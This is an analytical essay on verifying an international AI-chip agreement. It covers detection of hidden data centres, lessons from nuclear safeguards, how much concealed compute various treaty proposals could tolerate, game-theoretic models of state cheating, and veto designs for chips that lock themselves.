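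A chip agreement could make concealment riskier by banning measures meant to hide a data centre from satellites. Analysts who noticed such a measure would then have evidence of a violation before they knew what it hid. Baker reports that US–Soviet treaties similarly banned interference with satellites and other remote monitoring, including jamming and putting nets over mobile missiles.

The duty to declare chips helps in the same way. Without it, a newly discovered data centre might have many innocent explanations. If every large cluster must be in a declared facility, a large cluster found anywhere else is a violation, whatever its owner uses it for.

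### How much do several methods help?

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because they would combine methods. Each of their six ways of checking compliance, which they call layers, could be enough by itself if fully implemented. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and open-source information less robust and treat them only as supplements.

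If four independent methods each have a 50% chance of finding a site, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5^4, or about 6%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the government has hidden the site well enough to defeat all four. The chance of a miss is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06, or about 25%. Adding more methods that the same concealment would defeat could never bring it below 20%.

The layers may not be independent enough for old chips, partly because the technical layers cover only declared chips. These layers can help indirectly, by making it hard to move declared chips to a hidden site or use them for a forbidden purpose. But finding hidden chips depends mostly on informants, interviews and intelligence agencies, whose effectiveness Baker and colleagues call unclear.

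Second, several methods work less well against a small site, because it gives off less heat, uses less power, employs fewer people and leaves fewer records. The layers should therefore be much more likely to detect a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips than one of 1,000. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

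The chance of finding a hidden stock rises somewhat over time. An informant who stays silent this year may talk next year, perhaps after a change of government. Repeating the same satellite survey helps much less, because a disguise that worked last year will probably work again.

### What nuclear inspectors missed

Nuclear inspectors have had this problem for half a century. From the early 1970s, states that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons signed comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA. Inspectors verified the nuclear material these states declared, but had little power to look for anything else. Baker reports that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities that safeguards under these agreements did not reveal. But no state is known to have diverted enough material for a bomb from a facility under these safeguards.

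The gap was partly deliberate. Negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to discover and report secret facilities. They also thought that most states would find it too difficult to build a complete nuclear fuel cycle, and that governments wouldn't accept inspectors with wide access. Experts also say the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites at the time.

Iraq showed how dangerous the gap was. It came close to making nuclear weapons, partly in buildings next to the facilities that inspectors were visiting. Other governments learned this only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

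Intelligence agencies have been responsible for most discoveries of undeclared nuclear facilities. Baker identifies four states where the IAEA investigated such facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly or entirely with intelligence tips. In Iraq, inspectors used exceptional powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War.

Even so, the ordinary procedures produced an important clue in North Korea, where measurements at declared sites showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. A chip census could produce a similar clue if a state's purchase records listed more chips than inspectors could find.

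After Iraq, the IAEA and its members negotiated the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more kinds of nuclear activity and lets inspectors ask to visit almost any location. More than half of the states that had renounced nuclear weapons have adopted it. Baker considers it largely successful, and no major failure is publicly known.

But the protocol has rarely been tested. Baker knows of only one state, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying it, and Iran denies having done so. Inspectors using the protocol sampled three suspected Iranian sites and found man-made uranium particles at all three. No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant for producing nuclear fuel while under the protocol. The protocol may deter states from trying, or a state may have succeeded undetected.

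Baker gives some reasons to think few such secrets remain. States often want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige, so a government that builds them has a motive to say so. This argument is weaker for chips, because a government could use a secretly trained model for years without revealing where it came from.

### Getting into a suspected building

A satellite image may be ambiguous, and a document from an intelligence agency may be forged. Baker argues that inspectors are needed to turn such hints into evidence that other states will believe. In a challenge inspection, inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice, whether or not the state has declared it. The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives every member the right to request such an inspection, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

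A right to inspect undeclared sites may not deter much if governments are reluctant to use it. Under the older nuclear agreements, the IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first. It did not carry one out in Syria even after Israel had bombed a suspected reactor there. The nuclear test ban treaty, which hasn't entered into force, would require 30 of the 51 members of its executive council to approve an inspection. Under a chip agreement with a similar rule, a suspected training run might continue for weeks while governments gathered the votes.

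The Additional Protocol makes it easier for inspectors to get access. They can normally visit with 24 hours' notice, and they need not prove wrongdoing first. But a state that says it can't provide access to a location may offer an alternative, such as access to a neighbouring one. The IAEA can report a state to the Security Council simply because it can't verify the state's compliance, though it seldom does so without clearer evidence. Its evaluations can also be slow. For 2021, it was still assessing whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force.

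Governments would probably insist on similar exceptions for chips, because a hidden cluster could be in a military laboratory or an intelligence agency. An article in War on the Rocks argues that all extra assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves uncertainty. A state could have innocent reasons for keeping inspectors out of such a building, so a refusal would be suspicious but would not prove that it was hiding chips.

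Several lessons from nuclear verification apply to finding hidden chips. One is to search in two stages, as Baker describes, with analysts first using cheap methods that produce many false alarms and inspectors then visiting the most suspicious places. Intelligence agencies also need a way to pass tips to the treaty body, which is unlikely to find many sites alone. The right to inspect undeclared sites should be in the agreement from the start. The IAEA had to negotiate the Additional Protocol with states individually, and many still haven't accepted it.

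Questioning a government also helps, because a false explanation gives inspectors something to check. Iran told the IAEA that there had been no activity at one suspected location during a certain period, but commercial satellite images indicated otherwise. A government with a hidden data centre would have to give consistent explanations for its cooling equipment, electricity use and purchases.

The ability to find traces after the material has gone doesn't carry over from nuclear inspections to chips. Uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping a cloth over a surface. Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. If a government removed its chips before an inspection, inspectors might find heavy power cables, cooling pipes and an empty floor. These would show that the building could have held a data centre, but not how many chips it had held or what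 they had been used for.

The notice period would therefore matter more for chips than for uranium. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh more than 160 tonnes. Removing them all within 24 hours, while satellites monitored the roads, would be difficult. The servers for a hundred chips would weigh less than two tonnes, and a single lorry could take them away.

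Purchase records partly make up for the lack of physical traces. If chip makers' records show that a government's contractor received 5,000 chips but its building is empty, the contractor still has to explain where the chips went.

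## How much hidden compute could an agreement tolerate?

Searchers can probably find an undisguised site of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out a disguised one of that size or several times larger. Whether an agreement could survive such a site depends on what its owner could do with the chips before anyone found them. Inspectors would have time to look for a hidden cluster that needed eight years to exceed the agreement's training limit, but not for one that needed three days.

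### What a hidden cluster could train

Suppose each hidden chip has an H100's top speed of about 10^15 operations a second and uses 40% of it for useful work. (Earlier examples used 50%, but a hidden cluster would probably be a little less efficient.) The time to complete a training run is then as follows.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
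| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use the H100's faster 8-bit format at 50% of top speed. Under those assumptions, all the times in the table would be divided by 2.5.

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical limits. They are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and three others from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

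| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Time for 10,000 hidden H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | No figure | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |

The limits in these bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the number of hidden chips each ban could tolerate. If inspectors needed a year to find a hidden cluster, about 80 H100s could break the lowest limit in that time, about 800 could break Al Ramiah's, and about 80,000 could break a limit of 10^27. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting only the largest of these clusters.

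Miotti and colleagues would also ban very fast clusters, whatever their owners run on them, and so would Aguirre. Miotti's cap of 10^19 operations a second is the combined top speed of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's is ten times higher. Outsiders can reliably find undisguised clusters down to about the size that would break Miotti's cap.

A low limit on training computation is easier to break in secret, but breaking it may do less harm. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations partly because they don't expect a model trained with that much computation, using current algorithms, to be dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. A hidden cluster of 80 chips could therefore violate their treaty without threatening anyone. The number of hidden chips an agreement could tolerate depends on how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge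 that nobody knows this.

### How fast the danger level falls

Whatever that amount is today, it will probably be smaller next year. Estimates of how fast it falls have spread further apart since 2025.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates close to that, including a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

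The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how quickly the computation needed to match an existing model falls. Its author expects it to fall by a factor of 20 over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One reader objected that the analysis measures the falling cost of benchmark scores and so overstates progress in algorithms.

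*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) illustrates how weak the evidence is. It places models on a common scale of ability and compares those trained with similar amounts of computation. The yearly gain in ability ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on that scale, depending on which models it compared.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train today. The next table shows how these differences affect the number of years before a hidden stock could train an equally capable model in a run of twelve months or less.

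| Hidden H100s | If the requirement halves each year | If it falls threefold | If it falls twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 10.3 | 3.8 |

The last row is close to the extreme case in *The Closing Window* (2026), which warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. On these assumptions, that is about a decade away at threefold a year, but at twentyfold it could happen before the parties had finished replacing their old chips.

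A hidden stock of 1,000 chips might gain less from algorithmic progress than the average figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer design that current language models use and to a better balance between model size and training data. It finds that both changes help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a ban on large runs might also slow measured progress. But this finding relies on extrapolation from smaller experiments. Epoch AI's review suggests that better data may account for most of the gains, and a cheat could easily bring better data to a hidden site.

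Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient training to slow the fall in the computation it needs. If a ban cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a stock of 1,000 chips would take almost eleven years to become dangerous instead of four. They think verification is possible partly because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, whom inspectors could interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, from looking for covert projects to monitoring organisations that do high-risk work. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could be hard to detect, and that a single idea can matter. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

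### Many small sites and worn-out chips

A government could spread its hidden chips across many sites. Scher and Thiergart worry about training spread over many clusters of about 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 H100s, enough for 10^27 operations in 290 days, yet each would be too small for satellite analysts to find reliably. Slow connections between the sites would reduce training speed somewhat, and if they halved it, the run would take about 19 months.

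Using twenty sites also gives investigators twenty chances to find hidden compute. If each site had a 10% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 88%. One discovery might not stop the project, but other governments would then know what to look for.

Hidden chips also wear out, but better algorithms can easily outweigh the losses, as they can with the chips of non-members. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail annually to keep the danger constant, or 95% if it falls twentyfold. Chips in storage probably last longer than chips in use, so a patient government could keep most of them switched off until algorithms had improved.

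### Running a model that already exists

Limits on training don't help if a dangerous model already exists and a cheat can get a copy. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. A chip working at 10% of its top speed could generate about 500 tokens a second from a model with 100 billion parameters. A thousand hidden chips could run 10,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, although the same chips would need 79 years to complete a training run of 10^27 operations.

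A cheater might also modify an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each, and many of these are free to download. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban further training of existing models if it uses more than 10^23 operations, but 10,000 hidden H100s could reach that limit in seven hours.

This is why Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. An agreement that began afterwards would have to control every use of chips, not just training, and could tolerate far fewer hidden chips. It would also depend heavily on keeping the model secure.

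### When everyone else has disarmed

A hidden stock also matters more when its owner's rivals have fewer unrestricted chips. If a rival openly holds 5,000,000, a secret reserve of 100,000 adds little to the owner's power. If the rival has only 100,000 left, the reserve matches its entire stock. Once rivals have none, only the owner of the reserve can quickly start a forbidden training run.

The rival may still own millions of controlled chips, but under automatic enforcement it can't use them for forbidden training until the parties change the rules or its engineers defeat the controls. Either could take months. If the agreement relied only on verification, the rival's chips would have no such restriction, so it could start its own run as soon as it discovered the cheating.

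As one remedy, each side could keep an equal, declared reserve of unrestricted chips under seal. If both had 500,000, a government that had hidden another 100,000 would lead by only 6 to 5. This would make hiding chips less rewarding, but it would also make it easier to cheat openly, because either government could break the seals.

### Can those with more compute stay ahead?

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could tolerate a small number of hidden chips. They expect whoever has the most chips to keep the most capable models, which can help build defences before weaker actors catch up. It therefore wouldn't matter much if someone could eventually use a few thousand hidden chips to reach capabilities that were dangerous years earlier.

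How much warning would defenders get? If the leaders use R times as much computation as a hidden project, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor a each year, the hidden project will take about

log(R) / log(a) years

to match the leaders' present models. A lawful project with 1,000,000 chips has 100 times the computing power of a hidden one with 10,000. Defenders would have about 4.2 years at a threefold fall, or 1.5 years at a twentyfold fall. If the hidden project had 100,000 chips, they would have 2.1 years or about nine months.

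Four years might be enough to fix most of the software weaknesses that a new model could exploit. Scher and colleagues reply that some threats, possibly including biological weapons, may be too difficult to defend against however long the warning. Aarne and Petrie's argument is therefore stronger for computer security than for threats where attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

The claim that a small remainder of hidden compute is safe also assumes that those with more compute may use it. Under a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, the owner of 20 million controlled chips can't lawfully train a larger model than the owner of a few hundred. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed the legal maximum in three days and could do more than a hundred times as much in a year. The cheater would then have the most capable models, and the rest of the world would have to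 defend itself with weaker ones. The claim therefore holds only for agreements that let lawful developers keep building more capable models.

Aarne and Petrie partly accept this. They write that under very restrictive rules with a fixed limit, algorithmic progress could eventually make computations below the limit dangerous, and that older chips outside the system will inevitably cause the same problem.

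The opposing view, that ever smaller stocks of chips will be enough to reach a fixed level of danger, follows from the arithmetic as long as algorithms keep improving. But it also implies that no search will be good enough once the tolerable stock nears zero, since inspectors can't find the last hundred chips in a country. Scher and colleagues' own draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A thousand clusters of that size would contain 16,000 chips, and the only safeguards against combining them are the ban on doing so and whatever monitoring of sales the parties can manage. For an agreement with a fixed limit, slowing algorithmic research is therefore probably more useful than improving the search. The parties could also treat the agreement as a way to gain several years and plan how to use them.

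### A model of when cheating pays

Even a useful hidden reserve is harmless if its owner has no reason to use it. Aarne and Petrie examine that reason with a simple game between two major powers or blocs. Each can comply or secretly violate the agreement. If one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the agreement too, and they race. The model has four quantities:

- U(C), the value of an agreement that both sides keep, which is set at 1.
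- U(W), the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom), the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both.
- P(W|D), the chance that the side that cheats first goes on to win, provided there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Cheating is then worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), and a government does better to comply if

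U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The condition becomes 1.35 × P(W|D) < 1, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat has more than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep the chance well below that, since a cheat caught immediately has hardly any lead and about a 50% chance of winning.

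The result is sensitive to how much governments value winning. Raising that value from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit from 74% to 56%. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They suggest 2 to 10 for governments that value extra power in proportion to its size, while the value would be near 1 for governments content with their present position. They base the 10% on a survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They assume that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future those researchers had in mind.

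(They also state that complying is best, whatever the cheat's chance of winning, if P(doom) is above 1/U(W). Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W) instead. If winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed 33%, not 67%. If it is worth 4, the risk has to exceed 75%, not 25%.)

In the model, a hidden reserve raises P(W|D). Suppose a cheater with a large reserve has a 90% chance of winning if nobody notices in time and a 50% chance if somebody does. If winning is worth 1.5, inspectors need only about a 40% chance of noticing in time to deter cheating. If winning is worth 2, they need about 86%. With a smaller reserve that gives an undetected cheater only a 60% chance of winning, cheating is never worthwhile when winning is worth 1.5.

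Aarne and Petrie check only whether a government would cheat on a partner that complies. It might also cheat because it suspects the partner of having cheated already. Suppose that whoever cheats alone has a 70% chance of winning, and that if both cheat their chances are equal. Using the main example's other numbers, one government's payoffs are:

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
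| It complies | 1 | 0.405 |
| It cheats | 0.945 | 0.675 |

Complying is better by only 0.055 if the other side complies, and worse by 0.27 if the other side cheats. A government therefore does better by cheating if it thinks the chance that its partner is cheating is above 0.055 / (0.055 + 0.27), or about 17%. If being the only cheater gave just a 60% chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 58%. Smaller hidden stocks thus make an agreement more stable by reducing the reward for cheating and by making each side less afraid of being the only one to comply.

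### Verification, enforcement and what the model leaves out

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare the two ways of using controlled chips. Under verification only, a cheater's rivals can respond quickly, which keeps its chance of winning near 50%. But both sides have large amounts of unrestricted compute, so if the agreement fails, the race could be extremely fast and dangerous. That danger may help preserve the agreement, because a higher P(doom) makes cheating less attractive. Automatic enforcement prevents most violations, but a government that finds a way around it gains a bigger advantage while its rivals are still restricted, especially if a firmware flaw unlocks many chips at once.

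They apply the same test to joining. In their main example, a country that expects to win the race with 80% probability would get 1.08 from racing, so it wouldn't join an agreement worth 1. It might join if it feared catastrophe more, or if the weaker side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications in their model. The most important is probably that it treats losing to a rival as being as bad as extinction. If a government valued defeat at 0.3 instead of 0, cheating would be worthwhile above a 68% chance of winning rather than 74%. The model also treats every violation as a complete break with the agreement, whereas real governments might refuse one inspection or do some forbidden research without abandoning it. Aarne and Petrie think a pair of governments could recover from a small violation if the offender accepted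 more intrusive inspections, though finding one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others.

P(W|D) also reduces everything about timing to one number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. It proposes this condition as a test for Plan A, a scheme from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. The time available to respond shrinks, and measures that slow the lagging country's own research lengthen the time it needs to catch up. A research ban slows a cheat, but it may therefore also leave an honest rival less able to respond, a drawback that Scher and colleagues' case for the ban leaves out.

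### Leaving openly

A government could expel the inspectors and use its declared chips instead of building a hidden stock. One million monitored but unrestricted H100s could perform 10^27 operations in 29 days, while 10,000 hidden ones would take eight years. As long as declared stocks of that size remain, the last few thousand hidden chips are a minor part of the danger. The main difference from secret use is that everyone would notice an open withdrawal, and rivals with their own chips could respond at once.

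Scher and colleagues' draft would let a state withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice. Unusually, the draft would also require the state, before leaving, to hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Other members could still act against the state after it left if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

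A government that wanted to leave to train a forbidden model would be very unlikely to spend a year dismantling its data centres, so the notice period is more useful for telling an orderly departure from a hostile one. If a state expelled inspectors and kept its chips, other members would know that it had broken the agreement without waiting for proof of a training run.

### Responding in time

Koopmanschap and Barten do not address what governments should do after detection. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the executive council then called for a challenge inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. This is fast for arms control, but 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations before the explanation was due. A run of 10^27 operations on 100,000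 chips would take 290 days, and the same procedure would take only about a week of that.

A more serious problem is that the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification and by letting members act on credible evidence without the council's approval.

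Those actions would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. They would have to state publicly their target and what would make them stop, and other members would agree not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

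In Aarne and Petrie's model, a penalty reduces the value of cheating. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a government, winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a cheater has a 70% chance of winning. Cheating is then worth 1.26, so the expected penalty has to exceed 0.26. If half of cheaters were penalized, each penalty would have to exceed 0.52, or just over half the agreement's value. Sanctions might do that much harm to a small state, but the United States and China could both withstand much more.

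The precedents for force are also weaker than they look, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk nuclear war, and each government would know the other was reluctant to do it. Members would also have to know where the chips were, and they may not if the stock is hidden. If they found the site only after training had finished, destroying it wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere, though it would leave the cheat with fewer chips to run them on.

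## Why would rival states trust the controls and the inspections?

A government might refuse to install controlled chips even if it believed they worked as designed, because a rival might be able to switch them off and the inspectors might be spies. No chip agreement exists yet, but China, the United States and Nvidia have already argued in public about whether AI chips contain hidden controls.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

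On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors (hidden ways to control a device) in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume selling the H20 in China about two weeks earlier, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). The regulator also told Nvidia to submit supporting material, as China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports.

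The Chinese regulator that summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip gave two reasons, quoted by TRT World (2025). American lawmakers had called for tracking features on exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The first reason was accurate. Members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and in July a White House plan had called for exploring location checks on advanced chips, according to Transformer. But neither reason shows the H20 had a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that any of its chips did. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty.

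Nvidia went on to argue against such controls in general in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which calls a built-in off-switch a gift to hackers because anyone who found a way to use it could disable hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The government would have had access to the keys, but researchers found serious flaws in the design, and the government backdoor made users distrust it. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, but it accepts optional software that the customer controls.

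This argument is strongest against a switch that is secret or controlled by a single company or government, and the guarantee processor would be neither. But Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure still applies, because a flaw in the shared design could affect every controlled chip at once.

The dispute continued into 2026. In January, Chinese customs officers stopped shipments of the H200, a more powerful chip that Trump had just approved for sale to China, and officials gave no reason, according to 444's *Miután Trump megengedte, most Peking nem engedi az Nvidia egyik legerősebb AI-chipjének* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and Reuters. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists several possible motives, including security, support for Chinese chip makers and leverage in trade talks. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered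 about two million H200s for 2026, so the buyers were probably less worried about backdoors than the regulator was. If the real motive was industrial policy, even a perfect technical answer to the security concerns would not have ended the dispute. A treaty body would often be equally unsure why a government was objecting.

American policy was also hard to interpret from Beijing. When a House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the bill would not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a press release from the House's China committee, said that the bill required location verification. The bill let companies use audits or certificates instead, so ZDNet Korea's account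 is more accurate, but a Chinese official could reasonably have believed the committee.

In 2025 Nvidia defended optional software under the user's control, but in November 2026 it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia hasn't added an off-switch, and the software can't lock a chip the way a guarantee processor could. But the new requirement is some evidence for anyone who suspected in 2025 that tracking would become compulsory.

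Americans distrust Nvidia for the opposite reason. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, diverted chips to China. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom investigators suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Investigators have not confirmed either suspicion, but an agreement that relied on one manufacturer's word would now have critics in both Washington and Beijing.

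### The sovereignty objection

If a country's hospitals, banks and military planners all depended on controlled chips under automatic enforcement, the country would need foreign signatures every few months to keep the chips running. A rival that could withhold its signature would have leverage in any argument over tariffs or a disputed island, even if it never refused to sign. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military came to rely largely on AI, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country.

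The objection is stronger for small states. The key holders would most likely be today's great powers, so most of the world would live under rules it could not block. The agreement is meant to keep whoever builds the most capable AI from gaining a dangerous amount of power, but it could concentrate power in the key holders instead.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, answer that shared approval of updates and an open-source design would guard against this, and that the chips could check rules locally without reporting to a foreign regulator. Ammann helped write the flexHEG proposal, so this defence comes from one of its designers. A reader asked in a comment whether Xi Jinping would accept this solution.

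Xi probably wouldn't accept a share in a group decision if the others could outvote him. If a rule change needs seven of ten votes, a state needs four votes to block a change that would slow down the type of chip only it uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on enough votes for a veto. Their basic design gives a veto from the start to each of a few major states or blocs, called approvers. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, though they would have to agree among themselves.

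### What a veto protects and what it paralyses

Suppose states A, B and C must all sign every new set of rules, and each set expires after three months. If A and C propose halving the speed of a chip that only B manufactures, B can protect itself by refusing to sign, which vetoes the proposal.

In September, researchers discover how to train a dangerous model with less computation than the rules allow. A and C want to lower the limit, but B's companies lead in the new method, so B refuses again. B's veto now leaves all three exposed to the danger. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver most willing to take risks would in effect set the level of risk for everyone, and that adding approvers would make this worse.

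If the three can't agree on new rules by the expiry date, every controlled chip locks. B could use the deadline to extract concessions. If B had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could let the deadline pass, and only its rivals' data centres would shut down.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the old rules. This removes the deadline's threat but creates another way to cheat. After all three have signed a stricter update, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in a few of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

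With three approvers, the options are:

| Signatures an extension needs | Who can shut down all the chips by refusing | Who can secretly keep the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Any one | Only all three together |

In general, if there are n approvers and an extension needs e signatures, any n − e + 1 of them can cause a shutdown and any e can secretly keep the old rules. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. The arrangement in the middle row also puts a state without allies at risk, because the other two approvers could sign an extension, install it on their own chips and withhold the file from that state, whose chips would lock.

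Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies for secret extensions. Chips could attest to which rules they are running and block any return to older ones. But a state might evade this by claiming that some chips had been lost in transit and moving them to a hidden site, where nobody could check them. Alternatively, each approver's signing key could be kept inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The design would also need a plan in case one of these key-holding devices breaks.

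A separate operating licence could work in a similar way. If a signature from any one of several major states were enough to keep a chip running, they would all have to agree to shut it down. This would give a state good protection against a hostile neighbour, but a state that broke the agreement would also keep its chips running as long as one licensing state kept signing for it.

### A floor that nobody can remove

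Another answer to the lockdown problem is a baseline ruleset, a fixed set of permissions that remains when all others expire. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. For example, a chip could run anything if it confirmed that it was in a small cluster with slow outside connections, and chips anywhere could run certain models that the parties had previously approved as safe. A hospital would then keep its diagnostic software through a diplomatic crisis, and no majority could ban small models everywhere.

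With such a floor, states might not need extensions and would have less to fear from losing a vote. But Aarne and Petrie expect early devices to have great difficulty enforcing one, because a chip must reliably detect which cluster it is in and what it is running. They also doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if its hospitals kept working. And because the permission would be permanent for every state, the parties could not withdraw their approval of a model if researchers later found that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

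The parties could instead agree that rules may only become looser. They would start with a very strict set and add exceptions, so nobody would have to fear a harsher rule later. Users could decline any update they disliked, including one that repaired a security flaw, so a flaw that weakened the controls might remain on the chips of whoever wanted to exploit it.

Some governments might prefer to keep the full veto and the shutdown that comes with it. Aarne and Petrie also discuss this option, reasoning that AI development that affects everyone should need every major party's consent. A state falling behind could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Aarne and Petrie think the veto would be easier to accept if only research chips locked, while those serving the public ran on a baseline. The leading state would have to be very worried about AI before it agreed to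 give a weaker rival that much influence.

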